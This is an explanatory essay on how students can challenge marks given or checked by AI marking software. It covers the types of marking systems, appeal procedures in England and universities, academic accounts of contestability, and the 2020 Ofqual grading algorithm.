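# Contesting AI-assisted marking: what a fair challenge requires and whether explicit criteria make it possible

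## How AI-assisted marking works and where a mark can go wrong

AI-assisted assessment is marking in which software proposes, gives or checks a mark or feedback on a student's work, whether or not a person makes the final decision. Researchers worked on programs that mark essays and short answers long before large language models (LLMs) existed. An LLM is trained on text and can read an answer and a marking guide, then write out a mark with reasons. A teacher can now get a mark for an essay by pasting it into a chatbot.

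A student who thinks her mark is wrong needs a way to challenge it. The arguments she can usefully make depend on how the mark was produced and what kind of mistake she has found.

### Marks, mark schemes and markers

A mark is the number a piece of work gets. A grade is the band or class that follows from marks, such as a B at A level (the exams that many English students take at 18) or an upper second at university. Markers often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes the levels of performance on each. Exam boards call their version a mark scheme.

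Some mark schemes leave the marker far more to decide than others. Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper that England's exams regulator Ofqual published in January 2026, distinguishes three designs. An objective scheme gives one right answer, and the marker checks whether the student wrote it. A points-based scheme lists things worth credit, and the marker awards a point for each one the student includes. A levels-based scheme describes several standards of work, and the marker decides which description fits best, then picks a mark within that level's range. Levels-based schemes can be analytic, with separate descriptions for each criterion, or holistic, with a single overall description for each level.

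Williamson draws on studies by Suto and Greatorex, who found that exam markers use four strategies. In matching, the marker checks the answer line for a word given in the mark scheme, such as "oxygen". In scanning, the marker searches the whole answer for the word. Evaluating means weighing an answer's meaning, structure, accuracy and logic. Markers use scrutinising when an answer is long, unexpected or otherwise hard to compare with the scheme. Evaluating and scrutinising both depend on the marker's subject knowledge, her experience, and advice from the principal examiner.

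Multiple-choice tests and essays require academic expertise at different stages. In a multiple-choice test, it is needed to write the questions and the answer key, and then anyone, or any scanner, can do the marking. In an essay, much of the expertise is needed during marking. Williamson notes evidence that markers compare an answer with a standard in their heads as well as with the written criteria. In England's public exams, one person usually gives the mark. A second marker sees the answer only if it is selected for a quality check or queried after results day.

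### Four kinds of marking software

The simplest marking software applies fixed rules, such as "one mark for 'oxygen', and accept these misspellings". Ofqual does not count such software as AI, provided that human experts set the rules and the system cannot adapt beyond them. The four kinds of system that Williamson compares all do something more complicated.

The designers of a feature-based engine choose measurable features of a text, such as its length or the complexity of its vocabulary. There may be 1,500 of them. The designers then give the program answers that people have already marked, and it calculates how to weight the features so that its marks come close to the human ones.

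A neural network learns from marked answers without anyone choosing which features to measure. It consists of layers of numerical settings, sometimes millions or billions, and training adjusts them until the network's marks closely match the human marks. Even the people who built the network cannot tell from these settings why one essay got 11 and another got 14.

Developers make a fine-tuned LLM for marking by taking a general language model such as Google's BERT, already trained on a vast amount of text, and training it further on marked answers so that it sorts new answers into score points.

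A prompted LLM is not trained on marked answers. Someone gives a general-purpose model the mark scheme, the student's answer and perhaps a few marked examples, and asks for a mark. (Williamson's example is GPT-4, now several generations old.) The appeal is that one system can mark anything. The other three usually need a stock of marked answers to the same question, but English exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out first. However, the mark scheme is only in the prompt, and Williamson points out that telling a model to apply a scheme does not make the scheme part of the model.

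Her comparison of the four comes out like this:

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked answers | Fine-tuned LLM | Prompted LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an expert fully interpret how the mark arose? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the mark rest on qualities the test is meant to measure? | Designers control this | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation | Unknown without investigation |
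| Does the same answer always get the same mark? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily, but more often than with a prompted LLM | Not necessarily |
| Can the builders specify all the training data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Feature-based engines are interpretable, but this helps less than it might seem. An expert can see what counted towards a mark, but may disagree with it. For example, designers sometimes include essay length because it helps the engine agree with human markers, though the test isn't supposed to measure length. The student can at least object to the use of such a feature. In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the working paper, Handford and Williamson link the opacity of newer systems directly to challenges. They say a student will find it harder to dispute a mark if the explanation for it is unreliable or missing.

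Rerunning a feature-based engine on a disputed essay is pointless because it will return the same mark, including any mistake. A prompted LLM may well produce a different mark the second time, but there is no obvious reason to prefer either one. Williamson cites tests in which LLMs gave different outputs for the same prompt even at the setting meant to prevent this. Providers also update their models, sometimes without announcing it, so the system that marked an essay in May may no longer be available to test in July.

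### What the software is allowed to do

The same software can play different roles in marking. As sole marker, it gives the mark and no person reviews it. Ofqual does not allow this for the qualifications it regulates. As first marker, it proposes a mark and a person confirms or changes it, for every answer or for a sample. Williamson is unenthusiastic about checking every answer because it saves no work and because a reviewer who has seen the proposed mark tends to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring.

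When the software is used as a second marker, it marks the same answer as a person and its mark counts towards the result. The two marks might be averaged, with another person marking the answer if they differ widely. When the software is used as a quality check, its mark never counts and is only used to flag human marks that look too high or too low.

The University of Zurich's *Grading Platform* shows how far designers can take this last idea. It highlights passages that may relate to each rubric item, but doesn't indicate whether they meet it. It groups similar answers so that graders don't have to keep switching between types of answer, and it flags outliers for another look once grading is over. Graders never see the AI's own grades, but those grades determine the order in which they read the answers, so AI still plays a part in the human marking.

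Software can also write feedback and leave the mark to the teacher, or write both.

The best figures on how many teachers mark with AI come from TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers. About a third of teachers were using AI for work in 2024, and a quarter of those used it to assess or mark, which is roughly one teacher in twelve. The share of AI-using teachers who mark with it varies widely between countries, and in Uzbekistan it was 85%. Euronews (2025) reports from the same survey that 26% of teachers who used AI used it for marking and 31% used it to write text for student feedback or messages to parents. The OECD thinks uptake has probably grown since the survey.

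These figures combine teachers who copy the chatbot's mark into the gradebook, which in effect makes it the sole marker, with teachers who glance at it after settling on their own. For large exams, there are examples but no percentages. Williamson describes automated essay scoring as well established in the Graduate Record Examination, which applicants to graduate school take, and in the Test of English as a Foreign Language. In England, Ofqual calls AI promising for quality checks and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

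### One essay, four complaints

Suppose a university student submits an essay marked out of 20, with five marks for each of four criteria: thesis, evidence, structure and referencing. The pass mark is 12. An LLM with the rubric in its prompt gives her 3 for thesis, 2 for evidence, 4 for structure and 2 for referencing. These scores add up to 11, but her record shows 10, a fail. She could challenge the mark on at least four grounds.

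She might say that the sum is wrong, and it is, since 3, 2, 4 and 2 make 11. The corrected total is still a fail. Anyone with the four numbers can check the sum without reading the essay, and it makes no difference whether the model added badly or an administrator mistyped.

She might say that the software got a fact wrong. The rubric asks for six sources and she cited six, but the comment beside her referencing mark gives the number as four. To settle this, somebody has to count the sources in the essay. That takes little expertise, although it may be unclear whether an interview counts as a source, or whether two chapters from one book count as two. If the correct count is worth one more mark for referencing, her true total is 12 and she passes.

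Or she might say that the judgement is wrong. The AI gave her 2 for evidence, saying that she describes her sources without questioning them. She thinks she used them critically, and points to the page where she weighs two of them against each other. To settle this, someone who knows the subject has to read the page and the level descriptions and make a judgement, rather than add up or count anything, and two competent readers may disagree.

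Finally, she might accept every score but argue that a criterion itself is unfair. She might object that an essay on a single novel shouldn't need six sources, or that referencing shouldn't carry as much weight as the thesis. Rereading her essay or using a better model won't settle this, because she is challenging a decision made by whoever wrote the rubric. If she is right, her classmates' marks are in doubt too.

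All of these mistakes can happen without AI. Tes' *How many exam grades include marking errors?* reports, using Ofqual's statistics, that reviewers found a marking error in 198,880 of the 513,045 exam components they looked at after the summer 2025 exams, or 38.8%. Somebody had queried these components, so the rate for all marking must be much lower, but the figure is a useful reminder that the human marking we compare the software with also contains errors.

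### Checks, re-marks, appeals and complaints

Institutions have separate procedures for these disputes, and their names are easy to confuse. England's exam boards describe theirs in detail, so they are a good starting point even when the disputed mark is for a university essay.

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), to which the boards belong, sets out what a clerical check covers in its rulebook, *Post-Results Services* (2026): whether the examiner marked every part of the script, whether the marks add up, and whether the board recorded them correctly. Such a check would change the student's 10 to 11 but would not detect the two missing sources.

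Exam boards offer a "review of marking", which people often call a re-mark. It is narrower than a true re-mark, in which a new marker reads the work and gives it a fresh mark. At AQA, one of the largest boards, a second examiner checks the paper for genuine errors or unreasonable marking, and JCQ tells reviewers to correct such errors and not to mark the script again. This difference matters most for the student's complaint about evidence, because a new marker who liked her essay better could give it 3, while a reviewer would have to leave the 2 alone unless it was unreasonable. The miscounted sources seem like an error a reviewer should correct, but JCQ's category for factual slips covers tasks with only a right or wrong answer, which fits a short question better than one line of an essay rubric.

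A review can also lower a mark, so the school must get the student's written consent first. Grades rarely fall, however. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* reports 58,830 challenged grades at AS and A level in summer 2025. Exam boards raised 24.0% of them and lowered fewer than 0.1%.

An appeal is a request to reopen a decision on a stated ground, meaning a kind of error that the institution accepts as a reason to look again. Exam boards accept an appeal only after a review, and only the head can submit one for a pupil at a school. Few disputes get that far. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS, A level and project qualifications* records 1,930 GCSE, AS and A-level appeals in the 2024 to 2025 academic year, of which the boards upheld 1,095. After an appeal, the one remaining step is for the regulator to examine whether the board followed the rules. JCQ's *Post-Results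 Services, Summer 2026* (2026) states that the regulator will not review students' work at that stage and cannot change the grade, though it can ask the board to consider the appeal again.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles students' unresolved disputes with universities in England and Wales, treats any challenge to a decision on progress, assessment or awards as an academic appeal. Its *Good Practice Framework* (2022) lists the usual grounds, including procedural irregularity, bias, and personal circumstances that the examiners, for good reason, did not know about.

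Universities use the word "complaint" more narrowly than everyday speech, in which everything the student has said so far would count as one. The OIA defines a complaint as an expression of dissatisfaction with something the university did or failed to do, or with the standard of its service. If the course handbook promised that a lecturer would mark every essay and an LLM did it instead, an objection to that is a complaint. A request to change the mark normally goes through the appeals process.

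None of these procedures clearly covers her objection to the six-source rule. The arithmetic is correct, the reviewer has no error to correct, and most universities' appeal procedures exclude disputes about the marking criteria as well as the quality of the work. If the rubric contradicted the course handbook, she could complain about that. Otherwise, her most likely route is to have a student representative raise the objection on everyone's behalf, as the OIA suggests for general concerns about a university's policies.

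## What makes a decision contestable

A decision is contestable when the person it affects can challenge it on stated grounds before someone able to change it. A mark isn't contestable just because students can email a complaint or discuss it with a lecturer who has no power to change it.

Many conditions must hold before a decision meets this definition. Suppose the university has corrected the addition on the student's essay, so that she now has 11 and needs only the one mark she lost because her sources were miscounted. Few students will have a stronger case, but her challenge could still fail in seven ways.

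### Seven ways to lose a good case

If the student's transcript shows only "Fail", she won't know that software marked her essay or that it miscounted her sources, so she might never find out that there was anything to challenge. She also needs to be told how to challenge the mark. In a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users, cited in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation decision and 245 had chosen not to. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that some of those 245 didn't know how to appeal and some expected no response.

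She also needs the reasons for the mark and the evidence behind it. If she saw only "referencing: 2 out of 5", she couldn't spot the miscount. From the comment she can see that the software found four sources, but she needs the rubric to know that six were required. She may also need the file that the software read, in case the upload lost her last page. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) separates reasons from evidence with the example of someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73, which gives her an explanation but no way to check the score.

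Stewart also coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in seven areas, such as hiring, housing and welfare benefits, none of them education. Among the finished cases, people with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and people with none won 1 of 11. Stewart did all the coding alone, and in borderline cases counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case. Stewart thinks selection effects almost certainly contribute to the gap, and doesn't claim that access caused the wins.

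Six of the cases were against online platforms. The plaintiffs had full access to the evidence but lost every time, because a US law, Section 230, shields platforms from liability and left them with no ground that the court would accept. The student would be in the same position if her university heard appeals only about illness or breaches of procedure, and treated a miscount as part of the marking. Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021) raises the harder question of what grounds anyone has for contesting a result when the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended.

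Contesting a decision also requires standing, the right to bring a challenge. If a head teacher declines to submit a pupil's exam-board appeal, the pupil may have excellent grounds but no way to use them. A university that let only module leaders query AI marks would put its students in the same position.

The reviewer must be able to find the mistake and have the authority to correct it. An administrator can count to six but may have no authority to change a mark. A board of examiners can change it, but won't find the mistake if it sees only a spreadsheet of totals. If everyone agrees that the student is right but nobody updates the record, she still fails. Stewart calls this "standards without remedies".

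A successful challenge can come too late to help the student. If the university bars a student from the second year in September and accepts in November that she passed, she still loses the year. Students can also be harmed if their deadline for a challenge passes before the university releases the comments. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats defined timelines as part of what makes a review credible.

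Finally, the reply has to give reasons. "We treat two chapters of one book as a single source" is a reason she can accept or dispute at the next stage. If the reply is only "We have reviewed your mark and it remains 11", she can't tell whether anybody counted her sources. This condition is weaker than the other six because she doesn't need reasons if the reviewer simply changes the mark to 12.

### How much the student has to show

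In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability more narrowly, as providing information that someone can use as grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They treat everything else, such as legal safeguards, as background conditions. They also distinguish two standards of evidence. Information meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

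Huang and Grote adopt the triggering standard, and the essay example shows why that is sensible. A list of the student's six sources with page numbers is enough to get someone to count them. If the university required her to prove at the outset that the software had gone wrong, she might have to explain how the model arrived at a count of four, which even its developers could not do.

Huang and Grote write that the person affected has to detect the error, while *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) puts the burden of proof on the organisation running the system, which must show that its decision was fair. The two positions are compatible if the student has to raise a serious doubt and the university then has to defend the mark.

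What sort of evidence should actually reverse a decision? Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, offer a formal answer, and one of their examples is software that detects cheating. Let *p* be the probability that a student cheated, given the features of her work that the school measures. The school accuses anyone for whom *p* is above a threshold, τ. Freiesleben and colleagues then compare three decisions:

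- The normatively correct decision is to accuse her only if she cheated.
- The epistemically correct decision is to accuse her if the true value of *p*, given her true features, is above τ.
- The actual decision is to accuse her if the software's estimate of *p*, based on the features on file, is above τ.

If τ is 0.95, an innocent student whose work closely resembles a cheat's might have a true *p* of 0.97. The software would then accuse her falsely even though it did what the school wanted. To clear herself, she needs evidence that the features leave out, perhaps a set of saved drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues call this neglected overruling evidence. They also recognise two other kinds of evidence. One is an incorrect feature value, as when the school has filed another student's answers under her name. The other is predictive multiplicity, where other models with equally good support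 disagree about her case.

They are unimpressed by the explanations that AI researchers usually recommend for challenges. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. If that change should not have affected the result, the model must be wrong about some case close to hers, but it may still be right about hers.

The miscounted sources fit this scheme well, as an incorrect feature value. Her complaint about the evidence mark fits it badly, because no fact settles whether her use of sources deserves 2 or 3 in the way that a fact settles whether a student cheated. Her objection to the six-source rule doesn't fit at all, because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the decision-maker's own standards.

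### What contestability is not

A university could have any of five related virtues and still give her no way to contest the mark:

| Idea | What it means | How a university could have it without contestability |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | People can find out how the system works | The university publishes the prompt, the rubric and the software's error rate, and declares all marks final |
| Explainability | People can find out why the system gave a particular result | Every mark comes with a paragraph of reasons from an address that accepts no replies |
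| Accountability | Someone answers for how the system performs | The dean could lose her job over the error rate but can't reopen a single mark |
| Human oversight | A person watches the system and can step in | A lecturer approves each mark before release, and students can't ask for another look |
| Redress | Someone repairs the harm from a wrong decision | The university finds a counting fault and raises the marks it knows about, but won't hear from students it missed |

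Explainability is the easiest to mistake for contestability, partly because a challenge usually starts from an explanation. Stewart writes that "you can have perfect explanation with zero contestation capability". The organisation decides what goes into an explanation, whereas in a challenge the person affected chooses what to examine. They may also want a justification, which shows why the mark is right. An accurate account of how the software produced the mark won't necessarily do that.

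Human oversight is no substitute either. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that human control may fail to protect people, and could even make things worse for them, unless organisations keep testing whether it works. If a lecturer approves the 2 for referencing without counting, the software's error stands with human approval. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest is more than a right to human intervention or to object in general terms. On that view, a student who says "I deserve better than this" has not yet challenged the mark and would need to identify a specific error, such as "You counted four and there are six."

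Instead of a way to contest a mark, students are especially likely to receive what researchers call recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and contestability as backward-looking. For example, "Question your sources more and you could get 4 for evidence" is recourse, and it assumes that the 2 was right. This may be excellent teaching, but a student who thinks she did question her sources is being told to fix a fault she denies having.

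### One mark or the whole system

Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing contestability*, treated contestability as a property that designers build into a system. While designing a tool to assess and train psychotherapists, they proposed it as a new principle for systems that evaluate human behaviour. Their strategies, as Lyons and colleagues summarise them, were to test the system's accuracy, make its results traceable, train its users and keep monitoring it.

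A psychotherapist with this tool is both its user and the person it judges. In marking, the lecturer uses the software and the student gets the mark. Letting the lecturer challenge the software's output on screen may prevent mistakes, but it gives the student no say. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli (2019), in *Shaping Our Tools*, also focus on the software's user. They want contestable systems to keep professionals actively engaged with the software they use, and their main example is clinicians.

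Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, sees practical weaknesses in a right to request human intervention after a decision has been made. The people affected may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may also be biased. He proposes "contestability by design", which makes the means of contesting decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life. This includes consulting a representative sample of the people affected while the system is still in development.

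Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that the United States should add an individual right to contest AI decisions to its plans for regulating whole systems. They model it on due process, the legal tradition of entitling people to a fair procedure, and sort possible rights along two axes. The first is how much of the procedure is fixed in advance. A "contestation rule" sets details such as notice and deadlines, while a "contestation standard" grants only the right to contest and leaves the procedure to be worked out later. The second axis is whether the right provides only a procedure or also establishes the substantive grounds on which a challenge can succeed. England's exam boards, which publish their stages and definitions of error, are near the detailed end of both axes, while a course handbook that says "students may query their marks" is at the opposite end.

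In 2019 the Australian government consulted on AI ethics principles, one of which was that people should have an efficient process for challenging the use or output of an algorithm. Lyons and colleagues analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals or redress. Most envisaged a process like existing appeals against human decisions, with a human reviewer. Many wanted the right to challenge to be enforceable, and many wanted it to cover more than the output, for example the training data or the design. Very few discussed building a means of challenge into the system. Academics and businesses wrote most of the submissions, so they are a poor guide to what the public thinks and an even poorer one to what students think.

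The broadest account is a 2022 framework by Alfrink and colleagues, which calls for AI systems that are open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle. It combines five system features, including explanations and requests for human review, with six development practices. But Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge in *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) that nobody has validated the framework and that practitioners lack examples to follow.

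These accounts disagree about when people should be able to dispute a system, and whether they should dispute a single decision or the system that made it. An Australian welfare scheme shows why the second question matters. For four years the government used an automated system, now known as robo-debt, to compare welfare payments with tax returns and send people demands for money. The law required the government to prove each debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. According to Lyons and colleagues, some people won at a tribunal for reasons that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. The government conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refunds only after a class action. The individual debts were contestable by most of the seven conditions, but many people never contested theirs.

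*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which would help with this kind of problem. In a university, student representatives might use such a right to dispute the six-source rule before the course begins, or to demand a check of every essay once one miscount is found. An individual appeal is unsuited to the first task and slow for the second. But consultation in September won't reveal that the software will miscount one student's sources in May, so she needs an individual appeal whatever else the university offers.

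### Why anyone is owed a challenge

The most obvious reason to allow challenges is that they catch errors. A student knows her essay better than anyone and has a strong motive to check the marking. She may quickly notice an error that a quality check of one essay in twenty would probably miss.

But if this were the only reason for appeals, a university could drop them once it found something that caught more errors for the same money, such as a second marker for every borderline fail. Lyons and colleagues similarly argue that if contestability matters only as a means to the principles of transparency or fairness, an organisation can replace it with another means.

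Many people would feel that something was missing even if the second marker were very good. A mark is a judgement about a student's work, and it can decide whether she graduates. Letting her answer it treats her as someone with reasons of her own. Lyons and colleagues connect the ability to contest with dignity and autonomy, and some of the submissions they read called it a basic democratic right. This argument doesn't depend on accuracy, so it supports a hearing even for students who turn out to be wrong. It also applies to marks a lecturer gives without software. One submission questioned whether it matters if a person or an algorithm made the decision, so long as there is a proper basis for it and a way to appeal.

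Challenges also limit a university's power. The university chooses the software, writes the rubric and keeps the records, but a student who can demand reasons forces it to examine its own work. The Australian case suggests that this has a limited effect when people complain one at a time. An appeals process may also give institutions a reason to resist reform. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research group, on governments that used theirs this way.

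### Objections to a right of challenge

Administrators are likely to object first to the cost of challenges. AI marking saves money because nobody has to read every essay, but each challenge requires someone to read one. Suppose a lecturer needs 20 minutes per essay and there are 1,000 essays, or about 333 hours of marking. If 5% of students challenge their marks, the reviews take about 17 hours and most of the saving remains, but if half of them do, half the saving is lost. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that one challenge can expose a systemic error and so save money in the long run. That is plausible for a fault like the miscount, if the university then checks the other essays. It's less convincing for a disagreement about one student's use of evidence, which may not apply to any other essay.

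Another worry is finality. Universities have to award degrees and fill places, and a mark that anyone can reopen at any time isn't much use to an employer. Time limits and a fixed number of stages deal with most of this. It is harder to explain why the second answer should be better than the first. National Australia Bank told the Australian consultation that when a human remakes an automated decision, the result may be biased and hard to reproduce. This hardly matters for the miscount, since anyone can count again, but it matters for the evidence mark, because a second reader who prefers 3 isn't obviously more right than the software that gave 2. Exam boards partly address this by letting reviewers correct errors but not substitute their own preferences.

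Students with time, confidence or a lawyer in the family will use a right of challenge more than others, and if challenges often raise marks and seldom lower them, the results will favour those students. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recommends lowering the barriers and supporting collective challenges, so that people can pool their resources. When a university finds an error that affects several students, it can go further and correct it for all of them, whether or not they complained. No such remedy exists for matters of judgement, where a student who argues well may gain a mark that an equally deserving classmate never asks for.

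Students may also game the system. Those who learn exactly how the software marks can write for it, and anyone can have a chatbot draft a speculative challenge in the hope of a lucky second reading. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a model with changed inputs a limited number of times. The student could resubmit her essay with the references in another format to see whether the count rises to six, but she couldn't run 500 versions to find out what raises the mark. If she discovered that 300 words of padding earned an extra mark, that would be a fault in the marking, which the university should want to know about.

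Institutions can also manipulate the process. Huang and Grote discuss "explanation hacking", a term they take from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, in which a decision-maker picks the explanations that suit its own interests. A university could do this by sending the student the comment on her use of evidence, which would be hard to settle, and leaving out the comment that credits her with four sources, which she could check.

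## Published rules without a usable appeal: England's 2020 grades and Houston's teacher scores

A decision can meet several of the conditions for contestability and still leave people with no real way to challenge it. This happened in England in 2020, when exam boards used a statistical model to set school grades after the government cancelled exams. It also happened in Houston, Texas, where the school district rated teachers with a statistical model from 2011 to 2015. Neither model was an LLM, but in both places people badly wanted to dispute results that software had given them.

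### Grades without exams

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and asked for grades that followed a similar pattern to other years. Ofqual later told MPs that it had advised holding exams with social distancing.

For each student in each subject, schools instead sent the exam boards the grade her teachers thought she would most likely have got and her rank among everyone taking the subject at that school. They didn't send any of her work, which Ofqual's *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification* (2020) told them to keep in case a board had queries.

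The teachers' grades were generous. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), they would have raised the share of A-level entries getting the top grade, A*, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, so using the grades unadjusted would have been unfair to students with strict teachers. Ofqual therefore designed a model to adjust for these differences, a process it called standardisation.

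### How the model set a grade

For each school, subject and grade, the model predicted what percentage of this year's students should get that grade or better. The formula was

*P* = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

At A level, *c* is the percentage of the school's students who got that grade or better in 2017, 2018 and 2019. The rest of the formula adjusts for how the 2020 group had done at GCSE, the exams students take at 16. The boards used national records of how students with given GCSE results usually did in the subject to predict the percentage reaching the grade among the school's earlier students (*p*) and its 2020 students (*q*). Some students had no GCSE results that the boards could trace, so the formula shrinks the adjustment using *r*, the proportion of students with traceable results in 2020 or in the earlier years, whichever is lower.

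The boards then went down the teachers' rank order, assigning grades to match the prediction as closely as possible. Finally, they put all students on a national scale and set grade boundaries that kept the country's results in line with the national prediction. For a large enough group, the results depended on the teachers' rank order but not on the grades they had suggested.

Suppose a school enters 20 students for A-level history. It entered 20 in each of the previous three years, and 3 of those 60 failed, so 95% got an E (the lowest pass) or better. This year's students have slightly better GCSE results. Based on national records, their predicted pass rate is 97%, compared with 96% for the earlier students. The boards can trace GCSE results for 90% of students, so the school's predicted pass rate is 95 + 0.9 × (97 − 96) = 95.9%. Since 95.9% of 20 is 19.2, 19 students pass and the student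 ranked twentieth gets a U (a fail).

Even a D from her teachers would make no difference. She has about 61 marks on the national scale and an E starts at 100, so only a large shift in the final step would raise her to an E. If the three students who failed in earlier years had just reached an E, everyone in her class would have passed under the same calculation.

Ofqual's worked example has a similar result. Four of a school's 89 earlier students had failed, and the ranking step gives a U to the lowest-ranked of this year's 35 students.

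The boards treated small groups differently because a few past results are a poor guide to the next ones. They measured a group's size with the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the earlier entry, an average that stays close to the smaller number. If this mean was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the teachers' grades with the model's prediction, and above 15 they used the prediction alone. A class of 3 at a school with 9 earlier students has a mean of 4.5, so it would keep its teachers' grades. A class of 6 with 30 earlier students has a mean of 10, so the two sources would get equal weight.

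This rule helped students in subjects with small classes, where more of the generous grades were kept. The share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.2 points above it in maths.

The boards lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades teachers had submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Teachers had expected 0.3% of entries to fail, but after standardisation 1.8% did, about 10,800 extra fails among 718,276 entries.

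Ofqual had a reasonable case that the model worked well on average. When it tested the model on 2019 results, the predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. Ofqual judged this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary marking. But the tests had to assume that the rank orders were right, because teachers hadn't ranked their students in 2019. A model that was accurate on average could also still give an individual student the wrong grade, and Ofqual had no exam script to justify a fail to a student who disputed it.

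### Who could appeal, and about what

JCQ's *A guide to the awarding bodies’ appeals processes* (2020) kept the usual rule in England that only the head could appeal for a pupil, though a student could ask the school to reconsider if it refused. The head could appeal on three grounds:

- The board hadn't applied its procedures consistently, or hadn't followed them properly and fairly.
- The board had used the wrong data.
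- The board had issued the wrong result.

Ofqual's *Extraordinary regulatory framework* (2020), guidance dated the day after A-level results came out, defined "wrong data" too narrowly to cover our history student, whose grade came from other people's results. The term mainly covered slips, such as a school confusing two students with similar names or a board confusing two schools.

In exceptional cases, a school could also argue that its earlier students were a poor guide to the 2020 students. For example, it might have started admitting girls, or a major incident might have disrupted teaching for an earlier year group. A school could point out that the grades its teachers gave were spread very differently from its past results. This was probably the history student's best hope, but the school would normally need statistics about whole year groups. Ofqual ruled out appeals based on mock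 exams, standardised tests or any other evidence solely about how the 2020 students might have performed. Even a school that proved its point would win only if the board could find another calculation that was likely to be more accurate.

So the history student couldn't use her own essays or mock results to show that she deserved to pass. Ofqual had considered letting students challenge their teachers' grades and rankings, but decided against it for three reasons. Anyone hearing an appeal would have to be better placed than the teachers to judge how a student would have done, and Ofqual believed nobody was. Students would need to see their school's grades and rankings before these went to the exam boards, which might make the information less reliable. And moving one student up the rank order would push others down, so they would need a chance to appeal too.

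The first reason is a fair argument against second-guessing teachers, but the history student agrees with her teachers, who gave her a D that the model overrode. Ofqual had separately decided not to allow appeals about the model's operation or outcome, apart from the exceptional cases it later added. The second reason became much weaker once the results were out, because students could then ask their schools for the grade and the ranking.

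The third, more serious reason is that if the school moved her from twentieth to nineteenth, the student she displaced would fail instead. That is a good reason to hear both students, but it also suggests something is wrong with a system that requires one of them to fail.

She couldn't ask for an ordinary review of marking either, because no examiner had marked anything. Ofqual wrote that "we will never know" whether students would have done better in real exams. It offered an autumn exam series, and students could use whichever grade was higher. This gave them another chance to earn a grade, but no way to correct the first one before most university courses began.

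Students who suspected bias could also complain of malpractice or maladministration. Ofqual's *Student guide to appeals and malpractice or maladministration complaints* (2020) gives the example of a student whose class assessments were consistently at grades 5 to 7 in maths, physics and chemistry. His teachers gave him a 6 in both sciences but a 3 in maths, and the school refused to explain why. The exam board would probably investigate. But such complaints were about a school's conduct, and the history student had no complaint about how her school had acted.

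An appeal could also take too long. JCQ's target for the initial review was 42 days, so a school that appealed on results day, 13 August, might not hear until 24 September. The boards promised to make particular efforts when a university place was at stake.

Schools did have plenty of information, since they could ask for the teachers' grades and rankings that the board had used, the school's past results and its students' GCSE profiles. Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) described a film and factsheet about the model but said the precise details would not be published until results day. Robert Halfon, who chaired the Commons Education Committee, pointed out that the committee had called in early July for immediate publication so that the public could scrutinise the model. Earlier publication would have helped people object to the design while Ofqual could still change it, but it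 wouldn't have given the history student a ground of appeal.

### How the grades came to be withdrawn

On 12 August, the day before A-level results, the education secretary promised that students could appeal using a valid mock result. On Saturday 15 August, Ofqual published criteria for these appeals, which might have let a student's own work count, but it suspended the criteria within hours. Tes' *Ofqual* (2020) reports that Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained the suspension to MPs by saying that the education secretary had demanded the retraction of a statement his office had agreed to four hours earlier.

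Students were already protesting, and some had started legal action. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government abandoned the calculated grades. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* confirms that students received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. In BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*, Taylor says the "fundamental mistake" was to believe that the public would ever accept the system.

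The reversal gave the history student her D, but it came late for some others. About 15,000 applicants who had missed the grades for their first-choice university now met them, but some popular courses were already full. Even after the reversal, a student whose teachers had underrated her couldn't challenge their judgement.

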